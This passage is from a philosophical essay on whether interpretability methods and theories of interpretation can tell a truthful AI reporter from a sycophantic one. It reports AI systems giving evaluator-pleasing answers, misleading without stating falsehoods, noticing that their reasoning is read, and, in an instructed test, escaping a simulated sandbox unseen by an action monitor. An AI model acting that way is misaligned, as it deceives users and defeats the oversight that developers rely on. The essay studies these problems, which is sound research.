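Settled questions supply statements only for the outer two columns, where all four probes agree. Distinguishing the probes requires statements from both middle columns. Without true statements that the evaluator rejects, "true" looks the same as "true and accepted", and without false statements that the evaluator accepts, it looks the same as "true or accepted". If the evaluator thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Canberra is the capital" is a true statement the evaluator rejects, and "Sydney is the capital" is a false statement the evaluator accepts.

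Some existing data help a little to distinguish truth from majority belief. Azaria and Mitchell's statements include "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", on which most Westerners surely have no opinion, so a probe that tracked only majority belief would have nothing to detect. But a chemist would accept the statement, so it doesn't help distinguish truth from expert opinion.

The problem gets worse if the evaluator also labels the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a probe learns to predict the labels rather than the truth. If some labels are mistaken, a probe that reads common belief can score better than one that reads truth, just as the human simulator can outscore the direct translator in training.

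Games of chance can avoid this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, so that a probe should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. Researchers could add that the evaluator mistakenly believes four are yellow and six are purple. A probe that tracks truth should still return 0.4, while one that tracks the evaluator's opinion should return 0.6. If the real and believed numbers of purple balls in an urn of ten each range from 1 to 9, the two probabilities differ in 72 of the 81 combinations, and no expert has to label any of them. However, a model might represent the opinion of a person in a story differently from that of the people who rate its answers, so passing this test wouldn't prove that a probe works on real evaluators.

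### The same beliefs with different aims

Researchers can use a probe that passes such tests to tell some reporters apart. Suppose an evaluator believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and two reporters both say that it is. If the probe finds that one represents "Sydney is the capital" as true and the other represents "Canberra is the capital" as true, the first is sincerely mistaken and the second knows its answer is false. A probe that tracked the evaluator's opinion instead would return "Sydney" for both.

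The standards might also reveal a sycophant that has no relevant beliefs about the world. It could predict the evaluator's answer from the evaluator's past statements, without considering which city is the capital. A probe might still find a representation of the correct answer in its activations, left over from earlier training. But if changing it doesn't affect what the system does, the representation fails the use standard, like the forecasts that the nephew draws from his uncle.

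A more capable sycophant would probably use its own knowledge to predict the evaluator, because the easiest way to predict a well-informed evaluator is often to work out the right answer and then adjust for the evaluator's known mistakes. It would need accurate beliefs about everything the evaluator knows, and those beliefs could be as coherent and uniform as the truthful reporter's. They would also meet the use standard. If researchers made the sycophant represent "Paris is the capital of France" as false, it would expect the evaluator to reject that statement and would change its answer.

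Herrmann and Levinstein note, in discussing their standard of use, that having more true beliefs helps a model whether its goal is to tell the truth or to deceive. Its output depends on its goals as well as its beliefs, and we don't yet know enough about how models work to separate the two. A sycophantic model can therefore meet all four standards and differ from a truthful one only in its goal.

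Comparing a reporter's beliefs with its answers can sometimes reveal a difference in aim. If a system represents Canberra as Australia's capital but says "Sydney", it isn't reporting what it believes. But it might be playing a character or following an instruction to lose a quiz, rather than trying to please the evaluator. And when the evaluator is right, a sycophant's answers match its beliefs, so the comparison doesn't distinguish it from a truthful system.

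A reporter can also mislead people without saying anything it believes to be false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models can do this reliably. If someone asks whether the diamond is safe, a reporter that knows about the theft could reply that the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal. A probe that checks whether this reply is true would not flag it.

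To test for the aim directly, researchers would have to change a reporter's estimate of the truth and its estimate of the evaluator's opinion separately:

| Change inside the reporter | Truthful reporter | Sycophantic reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Its estimate of the truth changes, and its estimate of the opinion stays fixed | gives a different answer | gives the same answer |
| Its estimate of the opinion changes, and its estimate of the truth stays fixed | gives the same answer | gives a different answer |

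Researchers need to hold the other estimate fixed because a capable sycophant uses its estimate of the truth to predict the evaluator's opinion. If they changed the first estimate and let the
 second change with it, the sycophant's answer would change, as a truthful reporter's would. A truthful reporter may also treat the evaluator's opinion as evidence about the truth, so changing its estimate of that opinion could change its answer.

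Like disabling a component, this test could distinguish two reporters that agree on every possible input, if each keeps its two estimates in different states. But the test goes beyond the four standards, which concern only belief. To conclude that a positive result reveals an aim, and not just how information reaches the answer, we would need similar standards for goals, which Herrmann and Levinstein don't propose.

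## Where does Chalmers stand between behavior and mechanism?

A capable sycophant can share a truthful reporter's beliefs and differ from it only in its goal. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers asks for methods for reading both beliefs and goals from a system's internal workings. But in his later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he attributes belief-like states to chatbots from their behavior alone.

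### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining what a system does in terms of its propositional attitudes. He thinks much existing research achieves only conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system uses, such as *cat*, *plus* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. On one standard view, propositions are made of concepts. The same concepts can make different propositions, and a system can have different attitudes to each proposition.

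Suppose engineers find the concepts *Sydney*, *capital* and *user* active in a chatbot. The chatbot might be representing that Sydney is the capital, that it isn't, or that the user thinks it is. Now suppose they learn that the active proposition is "the user agrees with my answer". This could be a prediction, a goal, or something the chatbot is supposing to see what would follow. Only the goal would suggest sycophancy. In Chalmers's example about fairness, an AI system may believe that people from a certain group are often denied loans, or it may have this as a goal.

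Attitudes can also be dispositional or occurrent. A dispositional attitude can persist while inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent attitude, such as a judgment someone is making now, is active at a particular time. Chalmers says that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations would encode occurrent ones. A chatbot could therefore have a lasting goal of pleasing its users that engineers would miss if they recorded its activations at the wrong moment.

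To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. For example, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

Chalmers accepts that engineers could in principle predict a system's behavior from its algorithm alone, often more accurately than from its attitudes. But an explanation based on the algorithm may be very hard for people to follow, and may not show why the system acted. For example, an engineer might calculate every answer a reporter will give without learning whether it gives those answers because they are true.

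### A log of a system's thoughts

The tool Chalmers wants is a thought logging system. It would take a description of an AI system's algorithm and states, plus any relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. His simple sample log comes from a chess player:

| Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win this game of chess |
| Judgment, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
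| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Moves the queen to f8 |

Lewis suggested a similar format in 1974. Each entry gives a proposition that Karl believes or desires, how strongly, and when. Chalmers would add other attitudes, and perhaps new notation for propositions that no human sentence expresses.

No log could list all of a system's attitudes, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. A log might instead cover only active attitudes or only the most important ones, or let people search for attitudes of a certain kind. A developer worried about sycophancy would want a searchable log to check whether the system has any goal that concerns its evaluator's approval.

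Such a log could also help explain inconsistent answers. If a chatbot's verdict depends on the prompt, Chalmers suggests that it makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. But a chatbot that says "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to another might judge both times that Canberra is the capital of Australia. We could use the log to tell whether its judgment had changed or only its answer.

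Chalmers describes an extension called reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier attitudes that produced it. In the chess example, the log would link the goal of moving the queen to the goal of winning and to the judgment that this move will win. Mechanism logging would also record the internal mechanism responsible for each attitude.

### What the interpreter may use

Davidson's interpreter worked only from behavior, while Lewis's could use every physical fact. Chalmers describes a third project, computational interpretation, in which the interpreter tries to work out a system's attitudes from its algorithm, its computational states and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

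Two reporters can differ in many of these facts even if they give the same answer to every possible input. But an interpreter also needs a theory of which attitudes those facts determine. Chalmers says nobody has anything close to a complete theory of this kind. He thinks partial theories are probably possible for certain systems or attitudes, and that work on AI may help improve them.

### Information and use

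Chalmers finds one or both of two principles in many existing theories of content. The information principle bases a state's content on what causes it. A state represents whatever it correlates with under relevant conditions, so a neuron that fires when a vertical edge is in view represents vertical edges. Researchers rely on this principle when they call an artificial unit a cat detector because pictures of cats activate it.

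Under the use principle, a state represents cats if it leads to further processing and behavior directed at cats. Researchers rely on this principle when they amplify a unit's activity and check whether the model starts producing text about cats.

Theories that explain representation by information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories that explain it by use handle abstract concepts better but often do not determine what a state represents. Many theorists therefore combine the two, as Chalmers does in his own theory.

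For the reporters, the result of the information principle can depend on which conditions count as relevant. Suppose a state inside a reporter marks statements as correct or incorrect, and the evaluator is right about 900 of 1,000 statements. The state matches both the truth and the evaluator's opinion on all 900. On the other 100, it matches the truth 95 times and the opinion five times. Over all 1,000 statements, it matches the truth 995 times and the opinion 905 times, so it carries more information about the truth. But if training included only the 900 and only training conditions count, the state carries equal information about both.

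### Tracing a fact through a network

Chalmers assesses four methods that researchers already use, beginning with causal tracing. In a well-known experiment, Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer output "Paris", and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought back "Paris". A middle layer mattered most, apart from the last layer, where they expected an effect. Researchers can adjust such a layer so that the model outputs "Rome" instead, and the edited model also generates advice to fly to Rome for people who want to see the tower.

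That advice is some evidence that the edit changed more than one sentence. But the edited model does not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome, so the change doesn't carry over to all the sentences it should. Causal tracing also tests only one fact at a time, which researchers must choose beforehand, and it has not yet been extended to goals. Chalmers points out that the method depends almost entirely on use, since it identifies what a state represents by its effect on the output.

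Recent work suggests that a model may not represent a fact in a single location. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read the fact from them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only this neuron would learn a concept the model was using, but not what the model was representing about anyone called John.

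### Probes for whole propositions

Some probes test whether a model represents a particular fact, rather than testing statements for truth in general. Chalmers cites probes that researchers trained on a language model's activity as it read about a miniature world, to test whether it represented a key as being in a chest. He also discusses the Othello model, whose activations revealed the state of the board. When researchers changed its representation of a square from black to white, it made moves that suited a white piece there, so the information in its activations and the way it used that information support the same interpretation.

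Training a separate probe for every proposition would be impractical. Feng and colleagues instead trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to tell which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. With 20 names and 20 countries, these three probes could cover 400 propositions. A similar method might someday link *the evaluator*, *accepts* and *the diamond is in the room*, which would help researchers find where a reporter represents its evaluator's opinion.

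Probes depend on labeled examples, which are especially hard to find for goals. To train a probe that distinguishes the goal of truth from the goal of approval, researchers would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew.

Correlations are also easy to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. If researchers run 1,000 tests and accept any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, they should expect about 50 false findings when there is nothing to find.

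Probes, and even causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. If someone claims that a state represents truth, an obvious alternative is that it represents what the evaluator accepts.

### What a "sycophancy" feature might be

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can recover the original activations. Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

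Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. One responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Researchers call interpretable units like this one features, and they labeled another "sycophancy".

Chalmers doubts that this feature represents a concept. It is active when the model is being sycophantic, but someone can flatter people without thinking about flattery, or even without having the concept. The feature may mark a trait of the model, as a fast pulse might mark nervousness. The model might instead have sycophancy as an explicit goal, but he says the results don't make this clear.

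If the feature is also active when the model reads about a courtier flattering a king, it may represent flattery as a concept. If amplifying it makes the model praise the user without mentioning flattery, a trait or goal is more likely. To distinguish a trait from a goal, researchers could tell the model that this user distrusts praise. A model that just has a habit of praising people might continue, but one whose goal is approval should stop.

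Even an explicit goal of being sycophantic would differ from the goal we have attributed to the sycophantic reporter, which is to get its evaluator to accept its answers. The reporter can have that goal without having any concept of sycophancy, so a search for the concept could miss the goal.

Because a sparse autoencoder can reveal features nobody was looking for, Chalmers thinks it could produce a running log of features, and perhaps of concepts. A thought log would also have to show how the concepts combine into propositions and which attitude the system has to each proposition. The Jacobian lens, a newer method that reads out concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers, has the same limitation. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved the lens so that it more reliably finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but *Sydney* and *approval*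 could appear in a readout whether the model was seeking approval or only predicting it.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought before they answer. Chalmers calls this text "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences and may state goals and probabilities. In the best case, it could serve as a thought log. But experiments by Turpin and colleagues suggest that models often give false reasons for their answers, and a chain of thought probably leaves out many important attitudes. Chain-of-thought methods are also of little use for a model that doesn't use written reasoning to reach its answers.

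Models now depend less on written reasoning than when he made this assessment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, says that developers typically have one AI system watch another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

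The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

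Working out what an evaluator wants to hear is probably easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a sycophantic model could do it without showing it in its written reasoning. A model may also detect that someone is reading that reasoning. In one test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A sycophantic model that detects this might write both its reasoning and its answer to win the evaluator's approval.

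Monitoring only models' actions has also become less reliable. 凤凰网 describes a test in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

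### Translating activations into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers can try to translate the models' activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two copies of the model they were studying. One copy learns to describe an activation in ordinary text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

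This training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped researchers find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. An entry such as "Judgment: this is a test" is much closer to what Chalmers wants than a list of active concepts, because it includes both a proposition and an attitude.

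Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, because models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to understand neural networks fully to safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Investigations of unwanted behavior also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

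A translator's text can be readable and still misinterpret an activation. Suppose an activation appears in training only when an answer is both true and acceptable to the user. "The model knows this is true" and "the model expects the user to agree" could then be equally useful for reconstructing the activation. The translator might write either one, and a low reconstruction error wouldn't show which was right.

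### What if content depends on the environment?

An externalist might object that no study of a system's computations can reveal all of its attitudes. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks just like water and takes its place. Our word "water" refers to H₂O, but the same word used by our twins there refers to XYZ. If thoughts work the same way, two computationally identical systems could be thinking about different things.

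Chalmers suggests several ways to handle mental content that depends on a system's environment. An interpreter could use facts about the environment as well as computational facts, although it may be hard to know which ones matter. It could also log only narrow content, which depends on a system's internal states alone. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have narrow content in addition to any content that depends on the environment. As a compromise, an interpreter can use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere. It might then log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", usually without losing much explanatory power.

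The same approach works for the sycophantic reporter. Suppose Ann judges one copy's answers and Bob judges another's. An externalist may say that the first copy wants Ann's approval and the second wants Bob's. Even if externalism makes it hard to say whose approval each copy wants, a log could describe both as wanting approval from whoever judges their answers, which is what a developer most needs to know.

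A further difficulty is that two models could end up with identical weights even though raters rewarded true answers in one case and agreeable answers in the other. If training gives internal states their functions, the two models could have different goals, although a log of their narrow content would list the same goals for both. A developer who only wants to predict their behavior could ignore the difference in history, because identical models will respond alike to the same inputs.

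### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces quasi-interpretivism. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes *p*, and quasi-desires work the same way. Congdon explains that this is exactly how interpretationists define belief. But they offer their definition as a theory of what belief is, while Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" will mean.

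Quasi-belief is a stipulated term, so it can be useful or useless, but it can't be wrong about belief. If Claude consistently speaks and acts as though animal welfare matters, we can say that it quasi-believes this. People can agree on that whether they think belief requires consciousness or think Claude really believes it. We can then discuss what a chatbot will do without first settling whether it has a mind.

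Two reporters that give the same outputs for every possible input have the same quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, because any interpretation that fits one's behavior also fits the other's. This holds even if several interpretations fit equally well. If the reporters have matched only on tested inputs, they may already have different quasi-desires, provided that "behavior" includes what they would do in other situations.

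Davidson would have to say that reporters that always behave alike have the same beliefs. Quasi-interpretivism doesn't imply this, because it leaves open what real beliefs are and whether language models have any. The reporters could share every quasi-desire while one really wants to tell the truth and the other really wants approval.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Chalmers wrote in the earlier paper that behaviorist approaches to interpretation had gradually fallen out of favor, but he later defined a set of attitudes, including quasi-beliefs, by behavior. These positions are compatible because he was asking how to discover a system's attitudes from its workings in the earlier paper, and needed a neutral way to describe what we are talking to in the later one. They would conflict if he meant quasi-beliefs to be the attitudes that a thought log should list.

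Chalmers's view of belief also leaves room for both behavior and mechanism. He thinks that several notions lie close to the ordinary word "belief", and that disputes about which one is really belief are at least partly verbal. Quasi-belief can be one of these notions, and a state identified by its causes and effects inside a system can be another. Both papers let us avoid disputes about machine minds. The first paper's generalized attitudes don't require a mind, but they still allow an interpreter to look inside the system, whereas quasi-beliefs set aside what is inside it.

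However, people could easily mistake a quasi-desire for the goal that produces a system's answers. Suppose a company says that its chatbot "wants to tell users the truth" and has only the chatbot's conversations as evidence. The claim is reasonable if it is about a quasi-desire. It would be misleading as a finding about the goal that produces the answers, because a log might list a different goal.

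### Different goals behind the same answers

Consider a sycophantic reporter whose evaluator knows everything the reporter knows and reasons perfectly. It gives the same answers as a truthful reporter on every possible input. After a thief has taken the diamond, complete logs of the two might nevertheless contain different entries:

| Type of entry | Truthful reporter | Sycophantic reporter |
|---|---|---|
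| Judgment | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Judgment | (none needed) | The evaluator will accept "The diamond is gone" |
| Goal | Give a true answer | Give an answer the evaluator will accept |
| Action | Says that the diamond is gone | Says that the diamond is gone |

Writing such a log would require a theory of what gives a goal its content. The information principle is little help, because having a goal doesn't normally correlate with achieving it. A chess player has the goal of winning whether she is winning or losing. The history of rewards can't settle the goal's content either if true answers were always acceptable.

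That leaves use. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, Chalmers ties a system's desires to what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. But the two reporters perform the same actions, and each answer is both true and acceptable. If use covers only outward behavior, the log will list the same goals for both, as quasi-interpretivism does. The log can list different goals only if use also includes effects inside the system, such as which estimate determines the answer.

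It would also have to distinguish what a system ultimately wants from what it wants as a means. A reporter might want to give a true answer, judge that the evaluator accepts exactly the true ones, and therefore aim for an answer the evaluator will accept. Another might start out wanting acceptance and aim for truth because of the same judgment. Their logs would contain the same two goals and the same judgment. Only the links added by reason logging would show which goal comes from the other.

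An engineer could test those links by removing the judgment about the evaluator from both reporters. The first should stop trying to match the evaluator and keep trying to give true answers, while the second should do the opposite. The test works only if each reporter represents that judgment separately from its goals. Training might instead have produced a single state that selects answers that are both true and acceptable, with nothing else in the system treating truth and acceptance differently. The log could then record only what Dennett would say, that the reporter aims to give the right answer.

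## Can charity, rationality or simplicity choose between the two interpretations?

When two interpretations explain the same answers equally well, interpretationists choose between them using further principles about what a subject is likely to believe and want. The hardest test for these principles is a pair of reporters that agree on every possible input, so that no further question could help. The verdict then depends on what the answers are like, and three patterns are worth comparing:

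- Blunt answers: both reporters always give the true answer, even to an evaluator who rejects it.
- Agreeable answers: both reporters always give the answer that the evaluator believes.
- Shared answers: the evaluator is never wrong, so the true answer is always the accepted one.

We can interpret a reporter as aiming at truth or at acceptance, whatever its pattern of behavior, as long as we adjust the beliefs we attribute to it.

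### Counting true beliefs

Davidson's principle of charity, without which he thought interpretation couldn't begin, favors the interpretation on which more of the subject's beliefs are true.

Beliefs are hard to count, but a toy example shows how the principle works. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and, except in the shared pattern, the evaluator is wrong about 100 of them. For each question, a reporter has one belief about the answer and one about which answer the evaluator will accept. Each interpretation needs only one of these two beliefs to explain what the reporter says, so charity lets us assume that the other is true. The table gives the number of true beliefs out of 2,000:

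| Answers | Truthful interpretation | Sycophantic interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Agreeable | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Shared | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Interpreting a reporter that gives blunt answers as sycophantic makes it wrong about the evaluator 100 times, and interpreting one that gives agreeable answers as truthful makes it wrong about the world 100 times. Charity therefore sensibly favors the truthful interpretation in the first case and the sycophantic one in the second, but it can't choose between them when truthful and sycophantic reporters would give the same answers.

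These totals assume that the interpreter knows the right answers. Davidson's interpreter judges truth by his own standards, and the interpreter may be the evaluator. An evaluator who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will count that as a true belief. With agreeable answers, he counts 2,000 true beliefs on either interpretation. With blunt answers, he counts 1,900 on either. He thinks the truthful interpretation makes the reporter wrong about Australia, and he knows the sycophantic one makes it wrong about what he believes. So counting true beliefs never helps a mistaken evaluator tell whether a reporter is flattering him.

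### Counting knowledge

Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'Intuitions' and Scepticism about Judgement*, rejected Davidson's principle and proposed that interpretation should maximize knowledge instead of truth. He wanted to answer skeptics who ask why our judgments should tend to be true. He argued that evolutionary explanations of this tendency assume what they should explain, and that we should look instead at what determines reference. He also objected that Davidson's principle would count it in an interpretation's favor if Stone Age people came out agreeing with many truths of quantum mechanics, as long as this fitted the structure of their sentences.

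A true belief can fall short of knowledge if it is true by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. This doesn't change the verdicts on blunt and agreeable answers, because a false belief can't be knowledge, but it can matter when the answers are shared. Suppose a reporter can read the SmartVault's predictor but has never had any information about the evaluator. The reporter's beliefs about the diamond can be knowledge, but its beliefs about what the evaluator will accept would be lucky guesses. The two interpretations still tie if we count only known judgments, since both can credit the reporter with knowing about the diamond, but the truthful one wins if we also count lucky guesses against an interpretation.

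Even this advantage disappears if the reporter has learned a lot about the evaluator. More generally, *Interpretation and knowledge maximization* (2012) argues against the principle and against two fallback positions suggested by Williamson's discussion. *Interpretive Charity and Content Externalism* argues that charity fits badly with externalism about content, whether we maximize knowledge or truth.

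### Reasonable beliefs and desires

Lewis wanted an interpretation on which the subject makes sense. Elliott shows that in later papers he divided this task between two kinds of principle. Principles of fit connect attitudes with evidence and behavior. In Lewis's simplified model, an interpretation consists of a probability function *P*, which describes how the subject forms beliefs, and a utility function *U*, which describes its basic values. After evidence *e*:

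the subject's credences = *P*(· | *e*), the probabilities given *e*

the subject's behavior = whatever has the highest expected utility by those credences and *U*

Both conditions must hold for evidence the subject might have received as well as evidence it did receive. Very different choices of *P* and *U* can meet these conditions, so Lewis added principles of humanity. These favor attitudes we would find reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life. For example, we should avoid attributing a basic craving for a saucer of mud, because nobody could make sense of it.

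J. Robert G. Williams has developed this approach furthest. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), he holds that the correct interpretation of a subject's internal states is the one that makes the subject most rational. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places this theory in the tradition of Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz illustrates the theory with Sally, an early human who moves out of the way of a flying rock. Presumably she believes that the rock is coming toward her and wants to avoid it. On a perverse interpretation, she believes that it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that moving will magically make it turn around. Both interpretations explain her movement. To exclude the perverse one, Williams requires the best interpretation to make Sally responsive to reasons as well as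 consistent. She has a reason to believe that the rock is coming, because her senses have the function of detecting such things, and she has a reason to avoid pain.

We can apply the same test to agreeable answers. Suppose a reporter is 99% sure that Canberra is the capital until a user says "Sydney", and then says "Sydney" too. On the truthful interpretation, the user's remark has changed its mind. But suppose that one person in five would wrongly name Sydney, and that everyone would name it if it really were the capital. After hearing the remark, a reasonable reporter's credence in Canberra would be:

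(0.99 × 0.2) ÷ (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.95

To fall below 0.5, the reporter would have to think that only about one person in a hundred makes this mistake. That view is unreasonable if the reporter has read a lot of text in which people make the mistake. The sycophantic interpretation doesn't require this view, so it is the better interpretation here. With blunt answers, the truthful interpretation is better, as it was on Dennett's principles, because the sycophantic one requires an odd belief about the evaluator.

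When both interpretations fit the same answers, both attribute reasonable beliefs, so we can compare only the desires they attribute. People want both truth and approval, so neither desire is as strange as a craving for mud. Someone who thinks truth is worth wanting for its own sake might find the truthful interpretation slightly more rational. But if training has always rewarded the reporter for approved answers, we might expect a subject with that history to want approval.

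Pautz notes that Williams says less about what makes desires reasonable than about what makes beliefs reasonable. Pautz suggests that pleasures and pains might supply the reasons for desires, but this wouldn't help with a system that has no experiences. Williams acknowledges a more general limit. To apply his theory to an alien mind, we would need an account of that mind's structure and of what is rational for it, and we don't have one.

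Lewis also asked for less rationality than Williams does. Elliott argues that Lewis wanted an interpretation to make people about as rational as we ordinarily expect, not as rational as possible. If a chatbot once says 17 × 6 = 112, Lewis's interpreter can call it a slip, whereas an interpreter determined to remove every error could suppose that the chatbot knew the answer was 102 but thought this user would prefer 112.

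### Natural contents and simpler accounts

Another of Lewis's principles favors beliefs and desires about natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. He added it because subjects who want or expect very odd things can behave just like ordinary ones. For example, something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we shouldn't interpret people as expecting emeralds first examined after that date to be grue. Nor should we interpret someone as wanting to live a long time if she wasn't born on a Monday, but an even number of weeks if she was.

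The principle that interpretation favors natural properties counts against gerrymandered aims, such as giving true answers to the questions that developers test and accepted answers to all the others. It doesn't clearly favor truth over acceptance, because true answers about diamonds, capital cities and arithmetic have no obvious physical feature in common, and neither do the answers an evaluator accepts. Williams thinks the principle holds only because of how human minds and rationality work, so he might not expect it to hold for every kind of machine.

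Simplicity looks more promising. Lewis and Williams used it to choose between theories of what a speaker's sentences mean, since many theories fit the sentences she has uttered but differ about those she hasn't. We can try using it to choose between interpretations of a system's aims too. When a truthful system and a sycophantic one would give the same answers, "it gives the true answer" seems simpler than "it works out the true answer, infers that the evaluator will accept it, and gives it for that reason".

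However, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. If "acceptable" were a basic word and we had to define "true" as "what a perfectly informed evaluator would accept", acceptance would be the simpler aim. As Pautz explains, Lewis measured simplicity in a language with words only for fundamental properties and relations. In that language, a definition of either aim would be very long, and nobody knows which would be shorter.

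Williams measures simplicity in the subject's own inner language, if it has one. The simplest interpretation could then differ between our two reporters, because one might have a basic symbol for truth and the other a basic symbol for acceptance. But we would have to look inside them to find out.

### Why matched reporters get the same verdict

Even if one of these principles chooses an interpretation, it will choose the same one for both reporters as long as we apply it only to what they do:

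1. Principles of interpretation rank the possible interpretations of a system, and the best interpretation is the one they rank highest.
2. The ranking depends only on the system's behavior, including what it would do on inputs it never receives.
3. The two reporters are exactly alike in this behavior.
4. So the best interpretation of one reporter is also the best interpretation of the other.
5. A system has the beliefs and aims that its best interpretation assigns to it.
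6. So the two reporters have the same beliefs and aims.

If two interpretations tie for one reporter, they also tie for the other. Better principles would change the ranking for both reporters in the same way. Similarly, a teacher who looks only at the answers on the page must give identical papers the same grade, whatever the marking scheme.

We stipulated that premise 3 is true of our reporters, though it is false of reporters that agree only on tested inputs. Premise 5 is interpretationism itself. An interpretationist who thinks the reporters differ must therefore deny premise 2. Williamson and Lewis already deny part of that premise, because what a subject knows or can reasonably believe depends on the evidence it has received. This difference in evidence could distinguish two reporters with different histories. If the two reporters have received the same evidence, the interpreter has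 to consider what goes on inside them.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known argument that a machine's internal workings matter. He imagined programmers who list every hour-long typed conversation where at least one party makes only sensible remarks. To give the machine a definite personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth.

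This machine would respond sensibly to anything a user typed, but Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies comes from the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would think him a genius until we learned how he did it. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

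By "intelligence" Block meant having any thought or reason at all, and he held that the machine has no mental states. We can imagine a reporter that works like this machine and always gives the same answers as our other two reporters. If Block is right, this third reporter has no beliefs or aims, so premise 2 is false.

This doesn't yet show that the truthful and sycophantic reporters differ in a way that matters. Block also imagined Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and he thought it would be chauvinist to deny that they are intelligent. So not all internal differences matter, and the reporters might differ only as we differ from the Martians.

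### Could anyone build it?

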